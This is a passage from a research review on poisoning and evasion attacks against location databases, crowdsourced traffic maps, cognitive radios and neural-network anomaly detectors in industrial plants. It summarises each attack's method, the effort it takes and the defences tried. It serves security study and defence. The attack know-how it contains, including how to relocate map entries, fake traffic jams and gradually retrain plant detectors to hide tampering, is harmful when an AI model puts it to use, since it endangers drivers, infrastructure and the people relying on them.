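After Tippenhauer and colleagues got Skyhook to list their campus access point in the city centre, they tried to move the entry by running a second access point with the same identifier on the campus for several days. Whenever people nearby looked up their position, their devices reported that identifier along with the others in range. Skyhook eventually moved the entry to the campus.

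The researchers present this as an attack on existing data that is hard to detect because ordinary users send the reports. But the original access point really was on the campus, so the experiment also corrected the team's earlier false entry. A few days of consistent reports outweighed the error, which is useful evidence of how such a map recovers. The test was also easy for the attacker, because no access point in the city centre was broadcasting that identifier and so no reports from there contradicted the new position. Tippenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works only if people look up their position much more often at the new place than at the old one. To relocate a busy café's router, an attacker would therefore need many more lookups at the new place than the customers make at the café.

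Genuine access points were another obstacle. When the team imitated New York access points in an area that Skyhook had already mapped, the iPod received identifiers for two places too far apart and gave no position. It showed New York only after the team jammed the genuine access points. An attacker who wants to plant a distant false entry in a built-up area would probably also have to jam genuine signals, which takes more effort and disrupts other people's wi-fi.

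Skyhook already checked its data for age and consistency and rescanned outdated areas, but the false entry got in anyway. Tippenhauer and colleagues suggest recognising access points by traits that are harder to copy than a broadcast identifier, such as how a particular model responds to malformed messages. Phones could test these responses without new hardware, but an attacker who had visited the access point could imitate them. The physical irregularities of each transmitter are much harder to forge, but measuring them would require special hardware in every phone. In either case, the provider would have to record the traits itself and stop accepting entries that users type in, so it would lose a cheap source of updates.

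They also suggest comparing the claimed position with the rough location of the internet address that sent the query. This could catch a jump from Europe to New York, but not a jump of one kilometre. An attacker can also disguise the address, and *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) lists relays, proxies and VPNs among the ways to do so.

That paper also attacks satellite and other wireless positioning together, as Liu and Papadimitratos did in the same year. Both attacks are evasion because they change the position that a device computes. They confirm that wi-fi and satellite signals are still easy to imitate, but they don't show that today's location databases would store the false position.

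### Virtual cars on a traffic map

The navigation app Waze estimates traffic speeds from its users' phones and lets users report accidents and other hazards. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) showed that software posing as phones could distort Waze's map. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives a longer account.

The team attacked the live service, but chose roads with no other Waze users, mostly in the early hours of the morning. They stopped a test if a real user came near, which happened twice. On 18 roads in five US states and British Columbia, one slow virtual car was always enough to create a traffic jam on the map. Waze's speed threshold for showing a jam depended on the road. It was 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, and 15 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit.

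On a busier road, honest drivers report normal speeds, so the team also ran slow and fast virtual cars together to learn how Waze combines conflicting reports. From the speeds on the map they inferred the rule

S = p · S_major + (1 − p) · S_avg

where p is the share of cars in the larger group, S_major is that group's speed and S_avg is the ordinary average over all the cars. Writing out the average gives

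S = [1 − (1 − p)²] · S_major + (1 − p)² · S_minor

so the smaller group's weight is the square of its share. If two cars out of five crawl along a highway at 10 mph while the others drive at 65, the slow cars have a weight of only 16%, and the map speed is 56 mph. With three slow cars out of five, their weight rises to 84% and the speed falls to 19 mph, well below the limit for a jam. A rule like this resists an attacker with less than half of the reports, but amplifies the influence of one with more than half. On a quiet road at night, more than half may mean two virtual cars.

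A false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if no other cars passed, but disappeared within two to five minutes once cars reported normal speeds. The team kept a jam on the map throughout a 50-minute test by sending three slow virtual cars past every ten minutes, even though two fast ones simulating honest drivers passed in the same interval. False accident reports lasted about 30 minutes. Two users in a row could remove one by marking it as "not there", but the attacker could prevent this by having another virtual car confirm the report in between.

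The error therefore lasted only briefly after the false reports stopped. Waze's live traffic layer behaves more like a running position estimate than like Skyhook's map, so "poisoning" is a loose term for this attack. It can still affect drivers, because Waze reroutes them when it estimates that a detour will be faster. The false accidents also appeared on Google Maps, but the false jams did not. If a service used the same reports to learn typical speeds for each hour of the week, a repeated attack could leave a longer-lasting error, though this is an inference from how such averages work.

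The team's defence targets how easily attackers can create virtual cars. From time to time, the service asks two nearby phones to prove they are close together, and stores an authenticated record of the meeting. Over months, these records link the phones into a network. An attacker with five real phones and 10,000 virtual cars can invent meetings among them, but virtual cars can't physically meet other users' phones, so every link to the rest of the network has to pass through the five real phones. This leaves the virtual cars in a cluster with few connections to everyone else, which software can find by starting from a few trusted locations.

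Wang and colleagues report that this defence greatly reduced the impact of the attacks in large simulations. It limits the number of devices an attacker can invent, so it would do little against someone pushing a cart full of real phones. It also doesn't help when honest phones report false positions because someone has spoofed their satellite signals. New users and people who drive on empty roads have few meetings, so a service that applied the defence strictly would probably reject some of them, even though it needs reports most on empty roads. Waze improved its security after the team told Google about their findings, so the measurements describe an older version of the service.

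### Radios that learn when a channel is free

Cognitive radios share frequencies by listening for a gap and transmitting in it. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (Shi, Erpek and colleagues, 2019) simulated a cognitive radio that divides time into slots and listens briefly at the start of each. A neural network then uses the ten most recent measurements to decide whether the channel is idle. Without an attack, the radio transmitted successfully in 95 of 96 idle slots, a throughput of 98.96%.

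The adversary listens to the same channel and trains its own neural network on the receiver's acknowledgements to predict the next successful transmission. When it predicts one, it transmits briefly while the radio is listening, so the radio classifies the channel as busy and stays silent. Throughput fell to 3.13%, or about three of the 96 slots. Despite the paper's title, this is evasion rather than poisoning, because the radio's network finished training before the attack and did not change. If the adversary had stopped, clean measurements would have restored normal performance within ten slots.

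Sagduyu and colleagues, including Shi and Erpek, then added retraining. Their radio first learned from 1,000 examples and later updated itself with 1,000 more that it collected while the adversary was active. They tested three kinds of interference: jamming the radio's data transmissions, transmitting while the radio was listening, and imitating a user with priority on the channel. The table gives the throughput in each case.

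| Interference | No attack | While the attack is on | After retraining on attacked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming data transmissions | 96% | 23% | 46% |
| Transmitting while the radio listens | 96% | 8% | 46% |
| Imitating a priority user | 80% | 12% | 74% |

The last column shows poisoning, by false labels in the jamming attack and by false measurements in the other two. In all three cases, the retrained network made errors in both directions. After the listening attack, it classified 65% of idle slots as busy, up from 3%, and 30% of busy slots as idle, up from 1%. It therefore missed chances to transmit and interfered with other users.

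Poisoning did less damage than evasion in every row, but the adversary had to be active only while the radio was collecting data. It could work out when that was by watching for the change in the radio's behaviour after each update. In the priority attack, the adversary could transmit 46% less often than in the listening attack and still reduce throughput to 12%, because the radio waits for two slots whenever it detects a priority user. But sending fewer false signals also put fewer false examples in the training data, and the retrained radio was almost as good as before.

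These figures come from a single simulated test of 500 slots. The paper reports that 85% of transmissions succeeded after the jamming attack on retraining, but its other figures imply a success rate of about 29%. Its error rates imply about 177 attempts (53 in idle slots and 124 in busy ones), and its throughput implies about 52 successes. The finding that performance stays poor after the interference stops doesn't depend on the 85% figure. The simulation covered only one round of retraining, so it can't show how many clean rounds would repair the network.

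As a defence, Sagduyu and colleagues propose that the radio occasionally make a wrong decision on purpose, when its network is most confident, so that the adversary trains on misleading outcomes. Too many wrong decisions would waste the channel, so the radio searches for the rate that gives the best throughput against an adversary who adapts. At a rate of 22%, throughput under the priority attack rose from 12% to 32%. The neighbouring rates of 21% and 23% both gave about 26%, so the best result is probably partly due to chance. Even 32% is far below the 80% achieved without an attack. The test used the evasion version of the attack, so it is only indirect evidence that the defence would protect retraining.

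### A classifier that learns without labels

The oldest radio experiment also has the strongest claim to a lasting effect. Unlicensed radios must give way to a frequency's licensed users, such as television stations. In *Security threats to signal classifiers using self-organizing maps*, Clancy and Khawar (2009) simulated an attack on radios that learn to tell licensed from unlicensed signals without labelled examples. The attacker altered its signals temporarily, and the other radios then permanently classified it as a licensed user and left the frequency to it.

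A self-organising map is a neural network in which each unit stores a typical signal, or prototype. When a new signal x arrives, the map finds the most similar prototype w and moves it towards the signal:

w ← w + η(x − w)

It also moves neighbouring units by a smaller amount. The update rule is the same as the phone monitor's, except that the map has several baselines and each signal updates the closest one.

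Suppose one number describes each signal, with the unlicensed prototype at 0 and the licensed prototype at 10. The border is halfway between them, at 5, so the attacker's ordinary signal, at 4, is on the unlicensed side. The attacker temporarily changes its signal to 5.5, just across the border. If each of these signals moves the licensed prototype a tenth of the way towards 5.5, and neighbouring units don't move, six signals move the prototype from 10 to about 7.9. The border is then at about 3.95, so when the attacker returns to its ordinary signal, the map classifies it as licensed.

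From then on, the attacker's ordinary transmissions maintain the error, because each one pulls the licensed prototype closer. But a genuine licensed signal can reverse it. In this example, one such signal at 10 moves the prototype back to 8.1 and the border to 4.05, which puts the attacker on the unlicensed side again. The error lasts only if the map stops learning while the error is in place, or if the attacker transmits much more than the genuine licensed user. The second condition may be easy to meet, because the frequencies that other radios want to share are those where the licensed user is silent.

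*Spectrum Sensing Security in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2010), a University of Maryland thesis, compared several classifiers that learn without labels. It found k-means, which sorts signals into groups around their averages, and a weighted method more robust than the alternatives. In simulation, chains of connecting signals, clusters of false points and random noise still degraded classification. Both works propose mitigations. Their classifiers are much simpler than the neural networks attacked in later studies, but the attacks exploit a weakness of learning without labels, which is that the classifier has no way to check whether a signal has landed on the wrong side of the border.

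### Sensors that pool their readings

One radio can miss a distant transmitter when a building blocks the signal, so groups of radios often send their readings to a central server, which decides for all of them whether a channel is free. In *When Attackers Meet AI*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested how well an attacker who controls some of the radios can mislead the server. They placed 20 receivers in and around a building and recorded 22 television channels for 100 hours. They then ran the attack and eight existing defences on the recordings.

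The attacker sees only its own sensors' readings and the decisions the server announces. At first, its sensors send their true readings while it trains six models to predict those decisions. This training took about 500 rounds of 30 seconds each, a little over four hours. Once the best model has been right at least 85% of the time, the attacker looks for the smallest change to its readings that would reverse that model's prediction, and reports the changed values.

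With two of the 20 sensors, the attacker disrupted 8% of the server's decisions, averaged over the eight defences. This rose to 34% with five sensors, 63% with eight and 72% with ten. The choice of sensors also mattered. One group of five outdoors disrupted 43% of decisions, while one group of five indoors disrupted only 17%. The number of compromised devices can therefore be a poor measure of an attacker's influence when some sensors receive much clearer signals than others.

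Luo and colleagues trained the server's decision rule on the first five hours of recordings, and the attack could not change its parameters. The false reports affected only the decisions they were meant to reverse, so this was evasion rather than poisoning. However, one of the eight defences keeps a trust score for each sensor and raises it when the sensor agrees with the final decision. The attacker corrupts this small learned baseline by sending true readings between attacks, then uses the trust gained in later attacks.

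The team's own defence limits what any group of sensors can do, without first deciding which sensors are malicious. For each group, the server estimates how often a change in that group's readings could reverse the decision. If this influence exceeds a limit, the server reduces the group's weight. For a group of k sensors out of n, the limit is

δ(k) = 1/(1 + e^(−c₁(k − n/2))) − c₂ Σ dⱼ

The first term rises with the size of the group and reaches one half when the group contains half of the sensors. In the second term, dⱼ measures how much sensor j's readings have changed since training, using the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how strict each part is. Twenty sensors can form more than a million groups, but checking groups of more than four sensors brought almost no further benefit. There are about 6,200 groups of four or fewer.

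When Luo and colleagues added the defence to existing defences against an attacker with eight sensors, it reduced disruption by around 80% on average. With the trust-based defence, for example, disruption fell from 45% to 9.5%. The defence was less effective on its own, reducing disruption from 85% to 27%, compared with 31% to 38% for four specialised defences. Without an attack, it raised the rate of wrong decisions slightly, from 0.2% to 0.8%. The results may depend on tuning, and the paper gives c₁ as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another. For a group of four sensors with unchanged readings, these values set the limit at 0.43 and 0.05 respectively.

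The second term also penalises honest sensors when their surroundings change. Luo and colleagues accept this, reasoning that the training data no longer describe such a sensor well, whatever the cause. In their own recordings, signal strengths changed noticeably from one 20-hour period to the next, so in a longer deployment the limit might apply to many honest sensors at once. If the server retrained to follow the change, the attacker's readings could enter the new training data, a case the experiment did not cover.

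Mitchell, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Learning-based Localization*, also falsified sensor reports to a trained model. The model is a neural network that locates a transmitter from the signal strengths that volunteers' devices report. They used measurements from a four-square-kilometre area around the University of Utah. In 3,000 tests, one false report with a random position and a plausible signal strength worsened the location estimate only about 10% of the time. An attacker who knew every reading and had a copy of the model could choose much more damaging values, but the researchers call this attacker unrealistic and include it as a worst case.

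Mitchell and colleagues found that filtering can reduce accuracy, which is a reason for caution about removing outliers before a system learns. One filter leaves out each report in turn and discards the most influential one if its removal moves the estimate by more than 50 metres. Against random false reports, this filter tended to make the estimates worse, because only a few sensors contributed much to each estimate and the filter often removed one of those. It worked well against a worst-case report of a falsely strong signal, but gave mixed results for a falsely weak one. Adversarial training, in which the defender continues training the model on examples of attacks, was more successful. It neutralised some attacks completely and improved accuracy by up to 65% in others, and the filters worked better when combined with it. All of the attacks were evasion, since the false reports affected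 only the current estimate.

### Comparing the cases

| Target and study | Attacker's share | Information the attacker used | How long the error lasted | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyhook's map (Tippenhauer and colleagues) | All reports about one access point | Public identifiers | Until other reports outweighed it | Live service |
| Waze (Wang and colleagues) | All cars on an empty road, or more than half on a shared one | The app's behaviour | Up to about 30 minutes | Live service |
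| Radio that retrains (Sagduyu and colleagues) | Part of 1,000 new examples | Overheard acknowledgements | Throughout the test after retraining | Simulation |
| Self-organising map (Clancy and Khawar) | Its own transmissions | The type of classifier | Permanently, according to the authors | Simulation |
| Radio that does not retrain (Shi and colleagues) | Chosen listening periods | Overheard acknowledgements | Only during the attack | Simulation |
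| Pooled sensing (Luo and colleagues) | 10% to 50% of sensors | Its own readings and the announced decisions | Only during the attack, apart from trust scores | Recorded signals |
| Transmitter location (Mitchell and colleagues) | As little as one report | From almost nothing to everything | Only during the attack | Recorded signals |

None of the attacks on live services needed a copy of the victim's model, but they altered only a map entry or a short-lived traffic estimate, which later reports could correct directly. All the cases in which false signals changed a trained model were simulations with one adversary and a regular pattern of background traffic. They show that a radio can learn a lasting error from the signals it receives, but they are weak evidence of how often this would succeed in a real city, where signals keep changing.

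Both live attacks also succeeded where honest reports were scarce. Skyhook had no other data about the unknown access point, and Waze had no other drivers on the test roads. The Waze team chose those roads to protect real users, so the tests are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a busy street at rush hour, where the attacker would need hundreds of virtual cars to form a majority. A provider can find its most exposed places by counting how many independent devices support each entry in its data.

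## How much false sensor data does it take to retrain a neural-network detector?

No formula gives the number of false readings an attacker needs to retrain a neural-network detector, as one does for a detector whose baseline is an average. A neural network's representation of normal behaviour is spread over thousands of parameters, so researchers have to run the attack and measure how much false data it takes. Kravchik and colleagues did this for detectors that monitor industrial plants. A single falsified stretch of readings was enough in the easiest cases, but in the hardest the attack still hadn't succeeded after 300 attempts.

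Their detector is an autoencoder. Its narrow middle layer has no room for every possible combination of readings, so training makes the network good at reconstructing the combinations that occur often, such as a tank level that rises while the inlet valve is open. The network takes in a sequence of consecutive readings from several sensors. It raises an alarm if

minₖ maxⱼ |x̂ₖⱼ − xₖⱼ| > τ

where xₖⱼ is the reading of sensor j at time k, x̂ₖⱼ is the network's reconstruction of it, and τ is the alarm threshold. At each moment, only the worst-reconstructed sensor counts, and its error must exceed τ at every moment in a short window. The readings are scaled so that each sensor's normal range has a width of 1. A threshold of 0.2 therefore tolerates an error of a fifth of the normal range.

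The network retrains on new readings that raised no alarm. As with the phone monitor, each stretch of false readings it retrains on lets it accept readings that are slightly further from the truth.

### How the attacker chooses the false readings

The attacker wants the network to reconstruct the readings of a planned attack well enough to raise no alarm. But the attacker can influence the network's parameters only through the plant's own training, which minimises the error over all the data, true and false. To test a set of false readings, the attacker has to work out what the network would learn from it and then try the planned attack on the retrained network.

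The attacker has to solve a two-level optimisation problem. The outer problem is to choose the false readings, and the inner problem is to train the plant's detector on them, which the attacker must repeat for every choice. The false readings must also not raise alarms.

Kravchik and colleagues build up the false data one sample at a time. Each sample is a stretch of readings covering at least one full cycle of the signal, because a shorter stretch would not fit the plant's normal rhythm. In interpolation, one of the two methods they compare for choosing the next sample, the attacker tries a stretch of readings partway between normal behaviour and the planned attack. If it raises no alarm, the network learns from it and the next attempt starts from there. If it raises an alarm, the next attempt is closer to normal.

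The back-gradient method requires more information than interpolation, because the attacker must know how the plant trains its network. Training consists of many small parameter updates, and a false reading can influence all of them. The method works backwards through these updates to calculate how a small change in each false reading would alter the final error on the planned attack, then changes the readings to reduce that error. Interpolation only requires knowing whether the detector would flag each sample, but the experiments used a copy of the detector to find out. Without a copy, the attacker would have to try each sample on the plant, where every failure raises an alarm.

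### Artificial signals

The first tests used noisy, linked sine waves, and the attacker falsified one. The original training data covered 20 cycles and each poisoning sample covered two, so ten samples were as long as the whole training set. With unlimited time, the poisoning methods could make the network accept almost any attack. But normal drift would undo very slow poisoning, and an operator might notice it, so the researchers stopped each attempt after 300 iterations.

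An attack's magnitude is the largest difference between the true and the false value. When the false value stayed within the sensor's normal range, the back-gradient method reached a magnitude of 0.9 at sequence lengths from 12 to 42, using between 12 and 85 samples. Interpolation did better on sequences of two readings, where it reached 0.8 with only six samples. It reached at most 0.4 at length 32, with 89 samples, and had no reported success at length 42.

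Many of these attacks needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. One attack with a magnitude of 0.4 needed 123 false samples, over twelve times the number in the training set. Kravchik and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector has some inherent robustness, since an attacker would struggle to feed in that much false data unnoticed.

False values above the normal range were harder to establish, and the largest magnitudes were between 0.3 and 0.5. The highest normal reading is 0.5, and the network's last layer can't produce a value above 1, which limits what the network can learn to reconstruct. Shifting the baseline doesn't raise this limit, so an attacker can't exceed it by continuing the attack for longer.

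### Seven attacks on a water-treatment plant

For more realistic data, Kravchik and colleagues used SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its public dataset records 51 sensor and actuator signals every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. The team chose seven attacks that falsify a water-level sensor's readings so that a tank overflows or runs dry. The recordings contain the false levels but not the true ones, so the team simulated each attack by making the same kind of change to normal data. The attacker controlled one sensor, and the detector modelled three or four signals.

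The table gives the number of poisoning samples that interpolation needed. A dash means that it failed within 300 iterations.

| Attack and false change in level | Threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, slow rise | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7, sudden rise | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 16, slow fall | 0.1 | 3 | – | – | – |
| 31, sudden fall | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
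| 32, sudden rise | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33, sudden rise | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36, sudden fall | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

With sequences of two readings and a threshold of 0.2, the attacker needed only one or two samples. With sequences of 30 readings and the same threshold, the attacker needed between 5 and 32. In longer sequences, each false reading is part of more overlapping patterns, and the network has to learn all of them before the reading passes.

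The threshold mattered at least as much. At 0.2, the two slow attacks needed only one or two samples at every length, because a gradual change produces a small error to begin with. At 0.1, the slow fall became impossible to hide at lengths of 10 or more.

The back-gradient method succeeded in 20 of the 28 combinations, compared with 25 for interpolation, and never hid attack 31. The researchers suggest that its small steps suit closely linked signals such as the sine waves, while larger steps work better on real sensors, whose signals are more loosely related. The more sophisticated mathematics was therefore of little benefit on this plant to an attacker with a copy of the detector.

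*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the study to two other water datasets. On BATADAL, a simulated distribution network, interpolation needed one to eight samples. On WADI, a physical testbed, it needed one to three samples at lengths up to 20. It failed at length 30, where the back-gradient method succeeded with 32 samples.

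Converting these counts into time makes them easier to judge. An attacker can send more reports per hour by inventing phones, but one who controls a level sensor has to wait for the plant to go through its cycles. The experiments retrained the network after every sample, but if a plant retrained once a month and each step depended on the network having learned the previous one, an 11-step attack would take most of a year. The papers don't make this conversion, but it suggests that the retraining schedule could slow an attacker more than the number of samples does.

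### Why an earlier version found the detector robust

The first version of this work, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, February 2020), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested ten SWaT attacks, including the seven above, and concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

None of the ten attacks could pass the detector at full strength, so the researchers tried weaker versions. Six still failed at a magnitude of 0.25, the smallest they list. The other four passed at reduced magnitudes, but one of these, attack 31, was so weak that it passed without poisoning. Adding two related signals to the detector blocked three of the four, and lowering its threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 blocked attack 31.

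The later version reversed some of these results under similar conditions. In 2020, attacks 33 and 36 failed once the detector modelled four signals. In the later version, attack 33 succeeded with two samples and attack 36 with one, even though the detector had the same four signals, threshold and sequence length of two. Neither of the later papers lists extra signals as a defence.

The difference most likely comes from the attack data. The 2020 version used the false values as recorded, and many were far outside anything in the training data. One water level was 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal level was 1. The later simulations changed normal readings by at most the width of the normal range. The versions also scale the data and train the network differently, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

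If the attack data do explain the difference, the two results are compatible, because the detector resists an attacker who uses an absurd value but is much weaker against one who uses a plausible value at the wrong time. An attacker would presumably choose the plausible value.

### Thresholds, sequence lengths and paired detectors

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest is to lower the alarm threshold, which increased the number of samples the attacks needed and eventually made them fail. On the SWaT data, the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. The default of 0.2 was four times as high as this plant needed, and many of the easiest successes were against a detector with that setting. However, the dataset covers only 11 days, and a plant that drifts over a year may need a higher threshold.

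The second defence is to model longer sequences. To measure how this affects detection, the researchers ran the detector on all the SWaT attacks and calculated its F1 score, which combines the proportion of alarms that are correct with the proportion of attacks detected. The score was 0.846 at length 1, 0.826 at length 10 and 0.824 at length 40. Almost all of the drop occurs between lengths 1 and 10, so an operator who already uses sequences of 10 loses very little by moving to 40.

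A test in the 2022 paper complicates this advice, because it suggests that longer sequences don't make a network much more resistant to false data. The researchers calculated poison for a detector with one sequence length and fed it to a detector with another, using sine waves and a magnitude of 0.4. Poison designed for a shorter sequence also worked on a longer one in 18 of 20 cases, but poison that had worked on a longer sequence worked on a shorter one in only 3 of 16.

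The test differed from normal operation only in that all the false samples entered the training set at once, without the detector checking them first. This suggests that longer sequences protect mainly by helping the detector flag false samples as they arrive. If so, an operator who lengthened the sequence but retrained on unscreened data would lose most of the benefit.

The third defence runs a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side, and either can raise the alarm. The table shows how many samples interpolation needed on the sine waves.

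| Detector | Magnitude 0.4 | Magnitude 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length 2 alone | 5 | 8 |
| Sequence length 22 alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

At magnitude 0.5, poisoning the pair required false data more than six times the size of the original training set. A sample that satisfies one network often fails the other, so the attacker has to take much smaller steps. The long-sequence detector was easier to poison than the short one here, contrary to the general pattern, so the pair's added resistance apparently comes from the difference between the two networks.

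Using two detectors together is the most promising of the defences, but it has the least evidence. The team tested it only on artificial signals and only against interpolation. They give no detection score for the pair, which matters because a system that lets either detector raise an alarm tends to produce more false alarms than either would alone.

### An attacker who lacks the exact model

Most of these tests assume a white-box attacker with a copy of the network. Kravchik and colleagues relaxed this assumption in 2022. They first changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, while the attacker still planned for the original one. In the paper's table, 13 of the 16 successful attacks (81%) still worked with one alternative optimiser and 9 (56%) with another. The paper's text gives the same counts out of 32 (40% and 28%), which makes not knowing the optimiser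 seem a bigger obstacle than it was.

Changing the type of network made much more difference. The team fed poison designed for an autoencoder to a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns along the sequence, and all 70 attempts failed to hide the attack. The poison still reduced the convolutional network's error by a similar amount, but not enough to bring it below the threshold. An attacker who knew that the plant used a different type of network might compensate by poisoning it further, but the experiment did not test this.

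### A plant that reacts

Recorded data have another weakness as a test, because nothing in a recording responds to a false reading. In a working plant, a controller that receives a false level reading opens or closes a valve, which changes the flow, the pressure and other levels, and the detector receives those changed measurements too.

The 2022 paper examines this question with the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant in which 20 controllers keep the process stable. The attacker falsified one sensor to force a shutdown elsewhere in the plant after the tampering had ended. The false data disturbed the process, so the other signals no longer matched the attacker's plan and the detector raised alarms. The disturbance also made the plant more likely to shut down too early.

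The team solved this by training two further models for the attacker. The first predicted how the other signals would respond to a false reading, and the second predicted whether the plant would shut down. Using both, all four planned attacks succeeded, after 11, 5, 4 and 4 samples. The detector had raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack before it was poisoned. Afterwards it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, but those came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

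The attacks needed few poisoned samples but a lot of preparation. The attacker's models learned from repeated trial attacks on the simulator, and the data for predicting shutdowns contained between 518 and 19,537 cases per attack. Nobody could run that many trials on a real plant without being noticed, so an attacker would need an accurate simulation of the particular site. The back-gradient method was too unpredictable to use on the simulator.

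Computing the false samples can take hours, but an attacker could do it in advance, as the researchers did for their simulator attacks. On the sine waves, one iteration took 28 to 84 seconds, so a full run of 300 took roughly two to seven hours, which the researchers consider too slow for poisoning in real time. The larger uncertainty is that nobody in these studies attacked a physical plant. The team decided against it because a thorough study would need hundreds or thousands of experiments, some of which could cause overheating or dangerous pressure.

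Later research has not filled the gap. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026) notes that corrupting industrial detectors during training has received much less direct study than evading them, and cites the two later Kravchik papers for the online case. It instead studies contamination of the supposedly normal data that engineers use to train the first model. This could be easier for an attacker who has access early enough, because no trained detector exists yet to reject the false readings.

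### Damage that appears in a single update

In the plant attacks, each accepted sample brings the network closer to the attacker's goal. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to postpone nearly all the visible damage. The attacker first alters the data so that the model still performs acceptably but becomes unusually sensitive to one particular batch. When the model trains on that batch, its accuracy drops in a single update, before anyone monitoring it can react. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that spreading the effect over many updates means the attacker doesn't need to change any of the data conspicuously.

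In the paper's most dramatic result, accuracy fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update. The test used federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in parameter changes instead of data. The attacker altered those changes directly, so the result doesn't apply to someone who falsifies signals.

The test of online learning is closer to an attack on a sensor feed, because the attacker could change only the data. The model classified small photographs, and the attacker made slight changes to the pixels. A poisoned batch reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points without the preparatory phase and by about 3 to 12 points after it. In one version of the attack, altering a tenth of the data reduced accuracy by 6 points.

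An operator might have noticed the preparation, which usually reduced accuracy from 83% to around 80% or 81%. The researchers ended it early if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80%. The attacker could also see the model's current state at every step, which is unrealistic for someone with a transmitter. Even so, the result suggests that comparing the model's accuracy before and after each update is not a reliable safeguard, because it may not reveal a problem until the last update.

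### Models that adapt to every batch

Some newer systems adjust themselves even more readily than the plant detector. In test-time adaptation, a trained model updates its parameters using the unlabelled inputs it is currently processing, so that it can handle conditions that were absent from its training. A common method recalculates the averages the network uses to rescale its internal signals. Those averages depend on the whole batch of inputs, so a few false inputs can change the model's output for the genuine ones in the same batch.

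*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reviews earlier attacks of this kind and reports that a few poisoned samples can substantially degrade such models on standard benchmarks. One attack it describes needs only a small fraction of the inputs in a batch to be malicious. Another doesn't require access to the victim's model. The attacker designs the inputs on a substitute model, and they remain effective against several adaptation methods.

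Those attacks tend to cause widespread errors, or errors across a whole category, which an operator can notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a more selective attack, in which the adapted model misclassifies only inputs that carry a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen, and handles everything else much as before. The attacker doesn't need access to the original training or its data, so a model that was clean when installed can develop the fault during use.

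This work concerns classifiers rather than plant detectors, and its figures can't be applied to sensors. The detector that Kravchik and colleagues attacked doesn't learn from readings that raise an alarm, and in their experiments this screening forced the attacker to move in small steps. A model that adapts to every batch without screening doesn't limit the attacker this way, so an engineer who adds test-time adaptation to a sensor system would have to add the screening separately.

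## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

People have falsified satellite signals and reported positions many times outside the laboratory, and services that relied on them have given wrong answers to drivers, pilots and ships' crews. Cases in which a service also learned a lasting error are much harder to find. Researchers have recently caused such errors on purpose in live services, but there appears to be no published case in which a criminal, an army or an accident caused one.

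Each stage needs different evidence. A transmitter traced to its site, or an admission by its operator, can show that the signals were false. A phone in Beirut that displays a position in Jordan shows that the output was wrong. To establish poisoning, someone has to test again with genuine signals and find that the error remains, as Tippenhauer and colleagues did with Skyhook's map. Few people outside research would think to do this, because a driver whose map works again has no reason to investigate.

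### Stolen freight, ghost drivers and a handcart

NBC News reported in 2026 that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of freight bound for American data centres since June. In one of the largest thefts, they spoofed the tracking coordinates so that nobody could follow the load. These details come from an Ars Technica summary reposted in *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for less reliance on GPS.

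The summary mentions spoofing in only one theft, although the headline makes it sound like the thieves' main method. Mostly they took over trucking companies' online accounts and used fake or unwitting drivers. It is also unclear from the summary whether they transmitted false satellite signals or altered the tracker's reports. RNTF adds a Mexican government estimate from 2020 that 85% of cargo thefts there involved a device that interferes with GPS. That figure includes jammers, which normally silence a tracker instead of making it report a false location, so it isn't a count of spoofing.

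"Ghost drivers" cheat ride-hailing companies and their passengers by falsifying their positions to disguise a detour or to simulate a pickup and a completed trip. Liu and Papadimitratos cite reports of apps automatically assigning such drivers. In *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) describe another possibility, that a driver makes a real trip look longer to raise the fare. Satellite spoofing is probably not the usual method. Liu and Papadimitratos consider it uncommon in everyday life because the equipment is expensive and hard to use on a moving target.

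In these frauds the company stores a false trip and charges a false fare. The false trip would become data poisoning if the company trained its fare or arrival-time estimates on it and those estimates were then wrong for later passengers. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened.

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert created a false traffic jam on Google Maps by pulling a handcart full of phones along a street. It is an odd case of spoofing because the phones really were moving slowly along that street, and the software mistook them for a line of cars. Authenticating the satellite signals or checking that each phone was a real device would not have prevented the error. The jam appeared in the live traffic display, where an error can disappear as soon as normal traffic returns. The demonstration didn't test whether Google also kept the slow speeds in any longer record of typical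 traffic.

### Phones, aircraft and ships near conflicts

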